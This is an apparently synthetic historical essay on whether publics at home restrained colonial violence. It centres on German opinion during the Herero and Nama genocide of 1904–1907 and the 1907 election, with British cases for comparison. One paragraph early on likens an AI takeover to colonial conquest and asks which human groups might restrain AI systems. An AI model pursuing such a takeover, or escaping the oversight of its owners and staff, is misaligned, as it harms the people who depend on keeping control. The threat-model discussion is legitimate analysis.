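# Home publics that endorsed colonial violence: Germany in 1904–1907 and Britain from 1857 to 1920

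## Home publics and the hope that they restrain violence abroad

Between the 1850s and the First World War, European states fought many wars against peoples in Africa and Asia, most of them thousands of miles from their own voters and taxpayers. The home public means the voters, newspaper readers, associations and crowds of the ruling country, which historians call the metropole. It does not include settlers, the Europeans who lived in a colony and wanted its land and labour for themselves. Home publics sometimes protested at colonial violence, but in several wars they tolerated it, cheered it or asked for more. Germany's election of January 1907 arose from a dispute over money for German South West Africa, now Namibia, where a large part of the Herero and Nama peoples had died in a war with German troops. British crowds celebrated victories in the South African War of 1899–1902, during which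 the army held Boer and African civilians in camps where tens of thousands died. Many people in Britain also wanted harsher measures than their government did, first during the Indian rebellion of 1857 and again after soldiers fired on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar in 1919.

These episodes count against an old hope, which is that the people at home will act as a brake on the men abroad.

### The restraint hypothesis

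The restraint hypothesis, as this hope may be called, starts from a difference of interest. A settler may gain a farm, a herd or cheap labour when soldiers clear a district, while a shopkeeper in the metropole gains almost nothing and pays part of the bill. The war that broke out on the frontier of the Cape Colony at the end of 1834 cost Britain £241,884 by a contemporary estimate, far more than the conquered land was worth. The metropole also sends the troops and the money, and its parliament can refuse both. People at home are easier to shame than settlers, too. A man who has ridden on a raid learns nothing from reading about it, but a churchgoer on the other side of the world may be appalled and write to a member of parliament. On this argument, people at home needn't be better than settlers, because they have less to lose by being decent, and if enough of them know what is going on, ministers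 who depend on their votes will restrain the men in the colony.

In *The Black Man's Burden* (1920), E. D. Morel held that British public opinion could prevent the ill-treatment of subject peoples, or at least mitigate it, and that this set Britain apart from the continental powers. He had more reason than most to believe in the power of public opinion. As a journalist, he had led the British campaign against forced labour in the Congo, which helped to make King Leopold II of Belgium give up his private rule there in 1908. His claim about what public opinion can do is separate from his claim about a difference between nations, and either could be true without the other.

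Modern comparative work lends the hypothesis some support. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Dark Side of Democracy*, argues that settler democracies were in some circumstances more murderous than more authoritarian colonial governments, and that cleansing became more murderous the more settlers controlled a colony's institutions. He also argues that stable democracies with constitutional guarantees for minorities are less likely to commit murderous cleansing than authoritarian or newly democratising states. Neither point directly concerns the home public. The first compares settlers with colonial governments, and a governor might prefer peace for reasons unrelated to opinion in London or Berlin. The second concerns guarantees for minorities inside the state, and the Herero had none in Berlin. More relevantly, Mann argues that colonial settlers went ahead because they believed they could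 force through a cleansed state at little physical or moral risk to themselves. Condemnation at home would presumably raise the moral risk and applause would lower it.

The best argument against the hypothesis, and one of the oldest, is in John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill fully agreed that settlers "most need to be held under powerful restraint", but he did not think voters at home would supply it. He argued that settlers have friends at home, newspapers and a shared language, so their complaints are heard and believed, while the subject population has no comparable access. A government that tries to protect that population usually finds it easier to give way than to defend itself in parliament. Mill cited the Spanish Crown, which made sincere but ineffectual efforts to protect the native peoples of its American empire. He doubted that it would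 have tried at all had it answered to Spanish opinion, which would have sided with "their Christian friends and relations". In his view, even philanthropic campaigns tended to help the wrong people, because the people in India who could reach the British press and Parliament were deposed rulers and privileged landholders.

Mill did see one use for the home public. When someone in Britain questioned an act of the Indian government, officials had to defend themselves openly, and one or two well-informed critics might then form a judgment worth having, even if everyone else's opinion was "several degrees worse than none". This is a much weaker hope than Morel's, since it relies on publicity and a few competent judges and expects nothing from most voters. Mill's own remedy was a permanent body of trained officials, with the home government keeping only a right of inspection and a veto. He had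 spent his career in the London offices of the East India Company, which was such a body, so his view should be discounted somewhat. But a House of Commons committee had taken a similar view in 1837. According to Towards Truth's online summary, *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)*, the committee's first suggestion was that the executive, meaning the colony's government, should be responsible for protecting native peoples.

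Some writers on AI risk compare a takeover by AI systems with colonial conquest, in which a small force with better technology and organisation subdued a larger population. The comparison raises the question of what softened conquest, when anything did, and the conscience of the people at home is an obvious candidate. AI systems have no homeland, but they or their operators might depend on the approval of owners, staff, devoted users or perhaps other AI systems. How much restraint to expect from these groups depends partly on how home publics behaved.

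### How opinion could reach a colony

The budget gave the German public its most direct means of restraining colonial violence. Men aged 25 and over elected the parliament, the Reichstag, which voted the budget but did not choose the government. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought it a mistake to imagine that public opinion swayed Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, as though Germany had a British or French constitution. Jeff Guilford's *Resources and Racism* follows a later historian, Geoff Eley, in rejecting that view and arguing that the Reichstag and the nationalist associations gave public opinion real influence over policy. The dispute over colonial funding supports this argument, at least for the period after Bismarck. A coalition led by the Social Democrats, the German socialist party, objected to the cost of the colonies and to reports of the war against the Herero, and blocked the funding.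 Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow responded by dissolving the Reichstag, so the deputies could keep using their power over the budget only if voters backed them.

Elections were a less precise check on colonial violence. A British general election could bring down a government, which a German one could not, but each voter had only one ballot to cover wages, schools, religion, Ireland and the empire, and the victims of colonial violence could not vote.

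Newspapers could report only what reached them. In 1898 British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the Upper Nile, where the British commander, Herbert Kitchener, controlled both the river and the telegraph line. *Jingoism, Public Opinion, and the New Imperialism* (Simon Potter, 2014) recounts that Kitchener waited more than a month before letting his French rival cable even a brief report to Paris, and that he also barred press correspondents from using the telegraph. A general who could keep a French officer's account from reaching Europe could certainly do the same to the people he was fighting.

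Subscriptions paid for much of the rest, including missionary societies, lecture tours, reform campaigns and colonial leagues. The number of subscribers mattered less than who they were. The Pan-German League, which pressed for German expansion, peaked at around 20,000 members, and Guilford attributes its influence to the prominent industrialists and intellectuals among them.

The hypothesis that home publics restrain violence abroad depends most on ministers' fear of scandal, because that fear could work before the public knew anything. One example comes from the Kisii district of British East Africa, now Kenya, where attackers in January 1908 wounded a British official named Northcote and killed two policemen and eleven porters. The colony sent troops. According to Owaahh's *The Legend of Otenyo*, a popular retelling, Winston Churchill, then the junior minister at the Colonial Office, cabled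 back that the affair looked like butchery and that the government's plans for the territory would suffer if the House of Commons heard of it. Owaahh reads this as veiled permission to keep killing. It seems more likely that Churchill was alarmed, though it is hard to tell from the message whether he was alarmed about the deaths or about the Commons.

The Commons did hear about the violence against the Kisii. On 27 February a member asked how many Africans the troops had killed or wounded. According to Hansard (1908), the official record of debates, Churchill replied that the King's African Rifles had reported no casualties of their own. He had seen an estimate of up to 160 Kisii killed and wounded, which he thought very likely too high. (Owaahh gives more than 160 dead.) The troops had also taken a very large number of cattle, which the government proposed to return gradually, partly in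 exchange for road-building. In July another member asked about the use of force to make Africans carry loads, and whether the colony meant to make innocent Kisii build roads to get their own cattle back. The minister replying, Colonel Seely, said he had no information on the carrying of loads but was calling for a report from the Governor (Hansard, 1908).

Violence against colonial subjects of other empires rarely received this kind of scrutiny, which came within weeks. But the scrutiny was weak. The only figures came from the side that had done the shooting, the minister played them down, and the only result in these exchanges was a request for a report. A minister who fears scandal can stop the killing or keep it quiet, and keeping it quiet is often easier.

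Members could also raise settlers' grievances at question time. In 1907 a Captain Grogan and several companions publicly flogged three Africans, after announcing their plan to draw a crowd. Hansard (1907) records that when the matter reached the Commons, one member wanted Churchill to inquire into discontent among the whites. Another, Cathcart Wason, asked whether the taking of African land had not caused much of that discontent. The exchange fits both of Mill's expectations, that someone would speak up for the settlers and that a single informed critic would answer.

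Exposure also depended on someone wanting to expose the violence. Rothstein (1908), in *Colonial Civilisation*, an article in a British socialist monthly, told readers indignant about the Congo to look first at their own colonies, but warned that this would be hard. The Congo had foreign missionaries backed by powerful groups with an interest in its scandals, he argued, while the British colonies had no such outsiders "to pry into the little secrets of the colonial administration". Rothstein was a polemicist and exaggerated, as the Kisii questions of the same year show. But his objection challenges the basis of Morel's case. Morel's great success was against a foreign king, and a public that denounces another country's atrocities may still be comfortable with its own.

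### Acquiescence, approval and pressure for more

"Public support" for a colonial war can mean acquiescence, approval or pressure for more violence. People acquiesce when they know of the violence, or easily could, and do nothing. They approve when they support it with a vote, a cheer, a letter or a gift. They press for more when they demand more violence than officials intended, such as mass executions where the governor had planned trials.

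The restraint hypothesis fails differently in each of these conditions, and each needs a different remedy. Where the public acquiesces, it could restrain ministers but doesn't, and a campaigner like Morel might change that by supplying facts. Where the public approves, facts may achieve nothing, since people already have them and are content; worse, ministers now have something to gain from the violence. Where the public presses for more violence, its influence adds to the killing, and anyone who cares about the victims should want ministers shielded from it. Mill feared this last situation. A historian who classes all three as "support" can't tell whether more democracy at home would have helped or hurt.

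Acquiescence, approval and pressure for more violence also need different evidence. Silence is evidence of acquiescence at most, and not even that when people had never heard of Kisii. Approval requires a positive act and reason to think the person knew what it endorsed, since many people could back a war without knowing what orders were given in it. Pressure for more violence is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing what officials meant to do, and the evidence for that is usually in minutes and private letters.

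### Judging opinion without polls

Nobody ran sample surveys of public opinion until the 1930s. Before then, politicians and editors asserted what the public thought, and Potter calls such claims "unverified and unverifiable". They were often bargaining tactics. During the Fashoda crisis, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, reportedly told the French ambassador that the state of English opinion ruled out a compromise, which let him present his refusal as beyond his control.

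"The public" also did not mean everybody. Edmund Burke had estimated it at about 400,000 men of substance, and Potter cites the historian Ross McKibbin's view that even in the 1920s and 1930s the phrase meant everyone except manual workers. In 1894 the Paris correspondent of *The Times* reported an excellent impression on French "public opinion", but explained that he meant the colonial enthusiasts around parliament and perhaps not the mass of the people, who took no interest in the Congo. A newspaper report from 1900 that the public demands vengeance may therefore describe the views of only a few clubs.

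Historians therefore rely on indirect evidence. Votes are the best of it because they are numerous and counted, but voters were also weighing every other issue, and no women and not all men could vote. Seats are weaker evidence. Guilford notes that the Social Democrats lost almost half their seats in 1907 and concludes that the German public had made its preference for empire clear. However, German constituencies without an outright majority held a run-off between the two leading candidates, so seats depended heavily on which parties combined against which, and a party could lose half its seats while losing a much smaller share of its voters. High turnout shows that people cared about something on the ballot, but it doesn't identify the issue.

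It is easy to read too much into crowds, because people come out for a holiday, a drink or a brother's safe return, and nobody counts those who stay indoors. Newspaper sales can be counted. The *Daily Mail*, founded in 1896 and priced at a halfpenny, had a circulation of almost a million by 1900. But readers bought it for many reasons, and Jean Chalaby, a media historian whom Potter discusses, thinks mass papers took up the empire because, unlike domestic politics, it offended no customers. Agreement among papers may also mean little. The journalist J. A. Hobson claimed that mining magnates had bought up the South African press before the war of 1899 and used it to supply British editors with reports. If so, a dozen matching reports could have one origin. Book sales show how many people bought a book, but not what they took from it.

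Donations look like stronger evidence because giving costs the donor money. But they measure how strongly people felt better than how many felt that way, since a few rich men can make up a large total. A donation to soldiers' widows also does not show support for burning farms.

Nearly all these traces overstate enthusiasm, because people who were quietly uneasy rarely bought tickets or joined processions. It helps to compare one election with the last, or a fund with its rival, and to read the private papers of ministers, who acted on what they believed opinion to be. Potter finds that Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary who took Britain into the South African War, thought there was too little popular enthusiasm for empire, and judges it highly unlikely that newspapers pushed statesmen into expansion at all. That is awkward for Morel as well as for those who blamed the war on the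 mob. If the press and the crowd could not drive ministers forward, separate evidence is needed to show that they could hold them back.

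## German opinion and the war against the Herero and Nama, 1904–1906

Until 1904 few Germans gave much thought to their colonies. Three officials had taken possession of German South West Africa in 1885, and from 1893 its governor, Theodor Leutwein, extended German rule mainly by treaty, playing some African leaders off against others. In *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*, the historian Jürgen Zimmerer (2024) estimates that 70,000 to 80,000 Herero, a cattle-keeping people, lived in the centre of the colony and 15,000 to 20,000 Nama in the south. Leutwein meant to turn both peoples into labourers for white farmers, but he had few troops and moved slowly.

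By the end of 1903 the Herero had little left to lose by fighting. Cattle plague had killed most of their herds, and locusts and malaria had followed. Traders were taking their cattle and land by fraud, and a planned railway to the copper mines would open a strip of Herero land on either side of the line to European farms (Reinhart Kössler and Henning Melber, *The Colonial Genocide in Namibia*, 2004). On 12 January 1904, while Leutwein and most of his roughly 700 soldiers were away in the south putting down a smaller revolt, fighting broke out at Okahandja. Historians still dispute who fired first. Within days the Herero held the whole centre of the colony except the forts. Germans called this an uprising, a word that denied the Herero the standing of a party to a war, as the sociologist Matthias Häussler notes in the introduction to his study of the war.

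### The massacre stories

The Herero paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, had told his followers not to attack women, children, missionaries or other African peoples. Kössler and Melber find that the Herero generally obeyed. They killed many male farmers but took women, children and missionaries to the German forts.

Rumours spread in Germany that the Herero had murdered and mutilated hundreds of men, women and children. Martin Kalb, in *Access and Destruction*, quotes an early report from a Captain Gudewill, who listed 44 settlers, women and children as "murdered and mostly mutilated", then 26 soldiers killed and 50 others dead. His total of 120 was close to later counts of 123 Germans killed in the first raids, but the report was misleading because it grouped women and children with the murdered settlers. A relief party that reached the fort at Okahandja on 15 January found it crowded with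 the families of dead farmers and traders. One member of the party wrote that the families had escaped there, but the Herero had probably let many of them through.

Frank Oliver Sobich's *Schwarze Bestien, rote Gefahr* ("Black Beasts, Red Peril", 2006) follows the war through the German daily press and the Reichstag. He finds that coverage concentrated on alleged Herero atrocities and changed how Germans pictured Africans. Before the war, they had mostly imagined a noble savage or a child in need of schooling. The newspapers added the image of a murderous beast, which gradually became more prominent than the older ones. According to Peter Walkenhorst's review of the book (2007), Germans used this image above all to justify the brutality of their own army.

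So the first endorsement of the war rested on bad information. Someone in Hamburg who wanted troops sent in January 1904 wanted to rescue besieged families and punish the reported murder of women. This was support for a war rather different from the one that followed, and it can't count as approval of extermination.

### How Leutwein lost the war to Trotha

In the colony, the missionary August Elger wrote on 10 February that everywhere he heard talk of hanging the Herero and shooting them to the last man. Settlers and newly arrived soldiers acted on this talk, and their massacres drove Herero who had stayed out of the war to join it. On 23 February Leutwein warned the Colonial Department in Berlin against the "ill-considered voices" that wanted the Herero annihilated. He thought it impossible to exterminate 60,000 or 70,000 people, and he wanted them alive as labourers and small cattle-breeders.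 But he also proposed to make them "politically dead" by breaking up their social order and confining them, including those who had taken no part in the fighting, to reservations just large enough to live on.

Even this was too mild for the settlers, who had long disliked Leutwein. He complained in turn that they behaved like a conquering army although "we had conquered nothing" (quoted in Jan-Bart Gewald, *The Herero genocide*, 2003). The historian Tilman Dedering, who read the colony's newspapers for a chapter in Eckl, Häussler and Akawa's *An Unresolved Issue* (2024), finds that Georg Wasserfall, editor of the main settler paper, regularly accused the administration of mollycoddling Africans. One contributor wrote in February 1904 that only armed force could hold the Herero down for the next two or three generations, and criticized the missionaries for preaching to them.

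The decision to replace Leutwein as commander came from Berlin, however. The Kaiser gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, a protégé of Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff. Trotha had a reputation for ruthlessness from earlier campaigns in East Africa and China, and he knew nothing of South West Africa. Lukas Grawe (2023), reviewing *The Herero Genocide*, the English edition of Häussler's study, reports Häussler's explanation that Berlin removed Leutwein from command because he relied too heavily on a negotiated settlement. Officials there wanted to crush the Herero as a society, economically and politically, and Trotha promised total victory. On this account, Leutwein and Berlin had much the same goal but disagreed about whether to negotiate, and Trotha's appointment did not yet mean that anyone in Berlin had decided on mass killing.

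The evidence shows that the German public approved of a large expedition and a quick victory, but it does not show much beyond that, and so gives little support to the idea that home opinion pushed Leutwein aside. German newspapers debated what the war was for, and the government, having sent an army thousands of miles, wanted a victory to show for it. The historian Susanne Kuß gives weight to the fear of losing face, both in Berlin and in Windhoek, the colonial capital. But the settlers did not feel that the nation was behind them. Contributors to Wasserfall's paper complained during 1904 that people in Germany showed a regrettable lack of interest in their struggle. They had a motive for complaining, since they wanted compensation for their losses, but the complaint would have been odd if the public had been clamouring for war. The pressure for more violence in the spring of 1904 is well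 documented among settlers and soldiers.

The settlers got a hearing in Berlin, as Mill would have predicted. They sent a deputation to lobby for compensation, and the German state eventually paid settlers, companies and even some Africans for war damage. After returning, one of the delegates, Erdmann-Haris, told a meeting in a Windhoek hotel in June 1905, to repeated applause, that mission schooling was dangerous because it gave Africans confused ideas of equality and human dignity.

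Volunteering is stronger evidence of enthusiasm at home than reading patriotic editorials, because volunteers risked typhus in the desert. Most of the German soldiers who fought in the colony had volunteered, and Gewald thinks that many of them wanted above all to prove themselves in war in Africa. Others hoped to settle there. The volunteers' reasons may therefore have had little to do with the Herero.

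### Bebel and the missionaries

The war had opponents from the start. On 17 March 1904 August Bebel, the leader of the Social Democrats, condemned it in the Reichstag, demanded that it end and refused to vote money for it. According to South African History Online's *German action in Herero Revolt is condemned in the Reichstag*, he called the Herero resistance a justified war of liberation. His comparison of the Herero to the ancient Germans who had fought Rome enraged the colonial lobby, according to Jacobin's *When German Socialists Mobilized Against Genocide in Namibia*.

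Bebel had already publicized reports of atrocities by German troops in China. In July 1900 the Kaiser had sent soldiers there with a speech telling them to take no prisoners and to make a name for themselves as the Huns once had. Soldiers wrote home describing what they did, and newspapers printed the letters. Bebel read one aloud in the Reichstag, in which a soldier described slaughtering every man, woman and child in his path and explained that the Kaiser had ordered it. Everyone in German politics must have known what such expeditions might involve. Yet many veterans of the China campaign volunteered again for South West Africa, under a general who had also served in China. The exposure had embarrassed the government but did not prevent it from doing the same thing four years later.

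The critics' demands had limits. Dedering cites a report in Wasserfall's paper that Bebel had placed the Herero at the lowest stage of cultural development. Wasserfall, a settler editor, had every reason to pick out that remark, but it suggests that Bebel, the colonisers' fiercest opponent in parliament, may have shared much of their picture of Africans. Sobich is harder on the Social Democrats and treats the party as blind to the danger of racist mass politics. Walkenhorst thinks this verdict goes much too far and points to the party's defence of national minorities inside Germany.

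The missionaries were better informed than Bebel but also more compromised. The Rhenish Missionary Society had worked among the Herero for decades, and some of its men had wanted German power there from the beginning. In 1889 the head of its Herero mission asked the government for at least 400 soldiers and two batteries of artillery. During the war, missionaries defended themselves against settlers who accused them of spoiling Africans. One missionary, Carl Wandres, wrote to Wasserfall's paper that the mission had had too little time "to tame the animal in the human being". When missionaries did protest, they objected to the killing but did not question German rule.

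### The Waterberg and the order of October 1904

Trotha declared martial law while still at sea. In June 1904 he authorised officers to shoot armed rebels without trial, but threatened severe punishment for soldiers who killed on their own initiative. Zimmerer reads the order as an attempt to control the spontaneous massacres by making terror official. In Windhoek, Leutwein urged Trotha to negotiate, arguing that the colony needed the Herero's labour. Trotha replied that it was to be a white man's colony and the whites could do their own work.

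Trotha took months to bring an army within reach of the Herero. Men, horses and food came ashore at Swakopmund, where drifting sand was closing the harbour, then went inland by narrow-gauge railway and finally by ox-wagon. The Herero had gathered with their families and cattle near a plateau called the Waterberg, apparently expecting a peace offer like those Leutwein used to make. Trotha attacked on 11 August 1904. He planned to surround them and had prisoner camps for 8,000 people built at Okahandja, but most of the Herero broke through the German line to the east and fled into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless semi-desert.

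German cavalry drove the Herero further into the desert. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who commanded a pursuing unit, later described following their tracks from well to well past heaps of cattle dead of thirst. He suggested to Trotha that the Herero had suffered enough and should be allowed to return, but Trotha refused. By the end of September the German troops were too short of water and supplies to go on. They occupied the waterholes along the edge of the desert, and on 2 October Trotha issued a proclamation to the Herero. It declared that they were no longer German subjects and must leave the country. Any Herero man found within its borders would be shot, armed or not, and women and children would be driven back or fired upon. Trotha offered 5,000 marks for Samuel Maharero. In an addition for his own troops, he told them to shoot over the heads of women and children to make them run, though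 the only place left to run was the desert, and said he expected the order to mean no more male prisoners.

Trotha justified the order with the atrocity stories of January, accusing the Herero of murder, robbery, and cutting off the ears and noses of wounded soldiers. Two days later he told Schlieffen, "I believe that the nation as such must be destroyed."

Most historians agree that this was genocide but disagree about how it came about. Jonas Kreienbaum, who surveys the debate in Eckl and colleagues' volume, divides them roughly into those who see a plan and those who see an escalation. Zimmerer argues that Trotha arrived with the outcome already in mind, and Trotha's diary partly supports this. Joachim Zeller's review for *The Namibian*, *Trotha's Diary Records Genocidal Intent*, quotes an entry of 1 July 1904, "The natives must be destroyed, see America", and another of 3 August that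 gives the destruction of the whole nation as the purpose of the war. But soldiers of the time also used the German word *Vernichtung* (destruction) for breaking an enemy's power to fight, and the prisoner camps at Okahandja are hard to explain if Trotha already meant to kill everyone.

Isabel Hull attributes the killing mainly to the army as an institution. In her account, German officers had learned to accept only total victory, so when the battle failed to produce it they pursued the Herero, and when the pursuit failed they turned to more extreme measures. She dates this change to mid-September, when Trotha's exhausted troops began chasing people, including women and children, away from the waterholes. Hull argues that civilian control would have stopped this process and that imperial Germany had too little of it. Kreienbaum objects that a civilian, the chancellor, did eventually stop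 the order. It seems to me that this objection only partly succeeds, because the chancellor acted after most of the killing, roughly as one would expect under weak civilian control.

Häussler dates the threshold later still, to the weeks after the proclamation, when Trotha could see that the Herero were dying in the desert because they could not reach British territory, and changed nothing. He attributes this to Trotha's shame, which turned to rage, at failing to deliver the crushing victory he had promised over people he despised. Zeller, in a review of the German edition of Häussler's study, adds that Häussler traces the excess to Trotha's fear of appearing weak in public, and the diary shows that the lack of applause from the German press hurt him deeply.

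Häussler argues that Trotha imagined a German audience that expected a triumph, and that its expectations made a negotiated peace look like disgrace. If he is right, the home public mattered to the killing in a way that votes and petitions don't show, without anyone having to ask for the death of the Herero. But the argument depends on reading Trotha's feelings from his diary, and Trotha also cared what the Kaiser and Schlieffen thought, so it's impossible to say how much the newspapers counted. Dedering is similarly cautious about the settlers' press. He doesn't think its racism led directly to genocide, only that it contributed to a climate in which extreme violence against Africans became easier to contemplate.

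Trotha drafted the order of October 1904 in the field, and nobody at home had asked for it. German opinion of the war can only have influenced it indirectly, through what Trotha believed the public wanted.

### Who had the order withdrawn

Chancellor Bülow persuaded the Kaiser to rescind the order in early December 1904. On 11 December Bülow telegraphed Trotha to set up camps to house and feed the surviving Herero.

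Zimmerer thinks that humanitarian concern had nothing to do with the decision to give up Trotha's order. Officials feared that other countries would use the order as propaganda against Germany, but the main reason was that the policy was failing. Typhus and malaria had spread through the army, which could not watch the whole edge of the desert, and small groups of Herero kept slipping back. Troops were also needed in the south, where the Nama had gone to war. Schlieffen's letter to Bülow of 23 November is the best single piece of evidence, because he wrote it before the decision was made. He agreed with Trotha's aim of annihilating the Herero or driving them out, and recommended giving up the order only because Trotha lacked the power to carry it out.

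Kössler and Melber give the critics more credit for the withdrawal of Trotha's order. They suggest that protests by missionaries who had seen the carnage may have contributed to it, along with the heated public debate, in which the Centre Party also questioned colonial policy. They quote Bebel telling the Reichstag that "a vile butcher" might wage war as Trotha did, and that such an order violated martial law, civilisation and Christianity. But they don't date the speech, which can help explain the withdrawal only if Bebel gave it before December 1904. Bebel had been attacking the war since March. The government ignored him then, and changed course after the generals ran into difficulties.

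Of the two groups, the missionaries have the better claim. They had seen what was happening, they had long-standing contacts with officials, and the government needed them. After December they ran the collection camps for Herero who came out of hiding. They were closer to Mill's one or two well-informed critics than to Morel's aroused nation. Much of the public opinion that did worry Berlin was foreign. Newspapers in South Africa were reporting that the Germans hanged their prisoners from trees, and Germany's rivals could be expected to use such stories.

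In a paper on violence in the Congo, China and Namibia, Gewald argues that colonial violence took a different form where civil society could check it and did. That may well be true of other colonies, but in South West Africa almost nobody could check the violence between August and December 1904, and far fewer Herero were still alive by the time the extermination order ended.

Economic interest gave settlers a reason for restraint that people in Germany lacked, which is awkward for the restraint hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, people at home should be milder because they gain nothing from conquest. Many settlers had called for extermination in January. By Christmas Eve the *Windhuker Nachrichten*, another settler paper, was printing the argument that physical extermination would be economic folly and that breaking up Herero society would be enough. Leutwein had said so all along. The settlers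 had no one to work their farms, so they had a selfish reason to want the Herero alive. Newspaper readers in Berlin had nothing to gain or lose from a massacre, so only conscience could restrain them.

### The Nama war and the camps

The Nama had supplied the Germans with auxiliaries until the battle of the Waterberg. In early October 1904 their most important leader, Hendrik Witbooi, then very old, turned against the Germans, probably because he had seen what happened to the Herero. Other Nama leaders joined him or fought their own wars, and all of them avoided a pitched battle. In April 1905 Trotha told them to surrender or suffer the fate of the Herero, whose end he described in some detail. He had troops occupy waterholes, as in the Omaheke. Häussler nevertheless finds that he was more flexible in the south and even tried to open peace talks, and suggests that this was because he had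 no personal orders from the Kaiser for this campaign. Witbooi died in action late in 1905, and Trotha went home in November. Some groups fought on until 1908.

The army sent Herero and Nama who surrendered to concentration camps, a name already familiar from the British camps in South Africa. It held them there to punish them and to keep them from helping the fighters, and it hired them out to private firms and public works. In July 1905 the deputy governor, Hans Tecklenburg, wrote that the more the Herero suffered physically now, the less inclined they would be to rebel for generations. He regretted so many deaths only as an economic loss.

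The worst camp was on Shark Island, off the southern port of Lüderitzbucht. Emil Laaf, a missionary there, described about 2,000 Herero prisoners weakened by hunger and unused to the cold, wet air, many of them dying of scurvy and intestinal disease. On 7 September 1906 another 1,700 people arrived, most of them Nama who had surrendered on a promise that they could live in their own district. Nearly 500 men blasted rock for a quay until so many fell ill that the work had to stop. On some days 27 people died. When Laaf and others asked to move the prisoners to the mainland, the regional commander, Berthold von Deimling, answered, by Laaf's account, that no Nama would leave the island alive while he was in charge. Estorff, the officer who had pleaded for the Herero in the desert, took command in 1907. He moved the camp that April, refusing to continue what he called executioner's duties, and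 the death rate fell sharply.

Historians still argue over whether the army intended these deaths. David Olusoga and Casper Erichsen call Shark Island the first death camp, and Zimmerer writes of annihilation through neglect. Kreienbaum sees the camps as a break with Trotha's policy and blames the deaths on supply failures, ignorance of how to treat scurvy, and racist indifference. Zimmerer and Kreienbaum may both be right about different officials, since Deimling's reply fits Zimmerer's view and Bülow's telegram fits Kreienbaum's.

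### How many died

No one counted the Herero before the war, so estimates of the dead differ widely. Gewald estimates that at least 80 per cent of them died. Sobich gives at least two thirds for the Herero and Nama together. Applied to Zimmerer's population of 70,000 to 80,000, those proportions give between about 47,000 and 64,000 Herero dead. Kössler and Melber start from a population of up to 100,000 and about 20,000 survivors, which gives as many as 80,000 dead. A catalogue entry at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum goes up to 100,000, which must be too high, because it would leave no survivors even on the largest estimate of the pre-war population. Kössler and Melber estimate that fewer than 10,000 of more than 20,000 Nama survived.

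The army's statistics record 7,682 deaths in the camps between October 1904 and March 1907, or 30 to 50 per cent of those interned. Even if the army missed half of the deaths, far more Herero died in the fighting and the desert than in the camps, and most of those deaths outside the camps must have occurred in the second half of 1904. Any restraint from Germany would have had to come within about four months of the battle of the Waterberg to prevent many of these deaths.

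### What Germans knew by 1906

Sobich establishes that both the German way of waging the war and the brutal internment were public knowledge at the time. Publishers sold picture postcards of the camps and of prisoners being hanged. One widely circulated image showed Herero skulls packed in crates for German scientists, with a caption explaining that Herero women had scraped them clean with broken glass. In its official history, published in 1906 and 1907, the General Staff wrote with pride that the "waterless Omaheke was to complete what German arms had started", meaning the annihilation of the Herero nation.

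The most popular account of the war was a novel, *Peter Moors Fahrt nach Südwest* ("Peter Moor's Journey to South West Africa"), published in 1906 by Gustav Frenssen, a former Lutheran pastor who had never been to the colony. Its hero is a young man who volunteers after hearing that the Herero have murdered the farmers with their wives and children, so the best-seller was repeating the rumour of January 1904 two years later. The story follows the army as it pursues the Herero towards the desert. Near the end, an officer tells Moor that these people deserved death before God and man, not for killing the farmers but because they had built no houses and dug no wells. Many who bought the book will have read it as an adventure, but they could not afterwards claim ignorance of what had happened in the Omaheke.

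By 1906, ignorance no longer explains much of the German public's response. Bebel's voters and some Catholics objected to the war, and plenty of other Germans presumably acquiesced without ever thinking about the camps. People who bought the postcards and enjoyed the official history went further and approved of a destruction they knew to be complete. Sobich's evidence comes mostly from newspapers and politicians, so it doesn't show how large each group was. There is still little sign that the public demanded more deaths than officials intended, and the officials' own aims left little more to demand.

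## The German election of January 1907

Germany held no national election during the war in South West Africa until the war was almost over. The previous Reichstag election was in June 1903, seven months before the fighting began. On 13 December 1906 a majority of deputies refused to fund the troops in the colony on the government's terms. Chancellor Bülow dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and the country voted early, on 25 January 1907, with run-offs in the following weeks. Contemporaries called it the "Hottentot election", after the derogatory German word for the Nama.

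The parties that had refused the money lost 29 seats between them. Bülow's supporters took this as the nation's verdict on the colonies, and so have some historians. But the vote totals support that interpretation less strongly than the seat counts do, and the parties did not quite ask voters to judge the war itself.

### Twenty-nine million marks

The Centre Party, the party of Catholic Germany, held the balance of power in the old Reichstag. According to Lahmann's *The Emergence of a Pro-colonial German Reichstag 1907*, it had supported colonial policy fairly consistently since the early 1890s, provided that Catholic missions could work freely and the colonies stayed cheap. It voted money for the war in 1904 and again in 1905, but refused to compensate settlers in full because it blamed their treatment of Africans for the rising. In 1906 one of its deputies, Matthias Erzberger, attacked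 the virtual monopoly that the Woermann shipping line and the outfitters Tippelskirch had on carrying and supplying the troops, which he said had cost taxpayers several million marks. That spring the Centre and the Social Democrats rejected a bill for settler compensation, a railway in the south of the colony and a separate Colonial Office.

Deputies were also exposing officials who had robbed, flogged or killed Africans in other colonies. Shortly before the budget vote, the Centre deputy Hermann Roeren described a civil servant in Togo who had his cook beaten so badly that the man died within a day. Roeren asked whether deputies could in conscience grant the colonies another penny. Bernhard Dernburg, a banker whom Bülow had made colonial director in September to clean up the administration, could not disprove the charges, but he accused Roeren of trying to blackmail the government by threatening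 to publish them. The government's supporters then paid less attention to the cook's death than to the Centre's supposed "Nebenregierung", a second government behind the real one.

The government wanted 29 million marks to continue the war. (Lahmann lists another nine million for the southern railway, which other accounts include in the 29.) The left liberals offered the full sum and asked only that the army reduce its force once it was safe, and Dernburg accepted their motion. The Centre offered 20 million and wanted the force of about 14,000 men cut to 8,000 by April 1907 and later to 2,500.

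The Centre and the government were therefore nine million marks apart, on a war that had already cost more than 400 million. Weitzel (2022), in *Das Thema Kolonialismus im Freiburger Reichstagswahlkampf 1906/1907*, cites a contemporary comment in the *Osnabrücker Zeitung* that the government had never kept to its budget during the fighting, so even the Centre's cut would have done little to limit its spending. Before the vote Bülow told the deputies that he could not "subscribe to such a capitulation". They defeated him by 177 votes to 168, and he dissolved the Reichstag without letting it vote on the Centre's motion. Sobich, whose study of the war in the German press Weitzel follows here, thinks the two sides could have reached a compromise at a later reading of the bill, but Bülow did not try for one.

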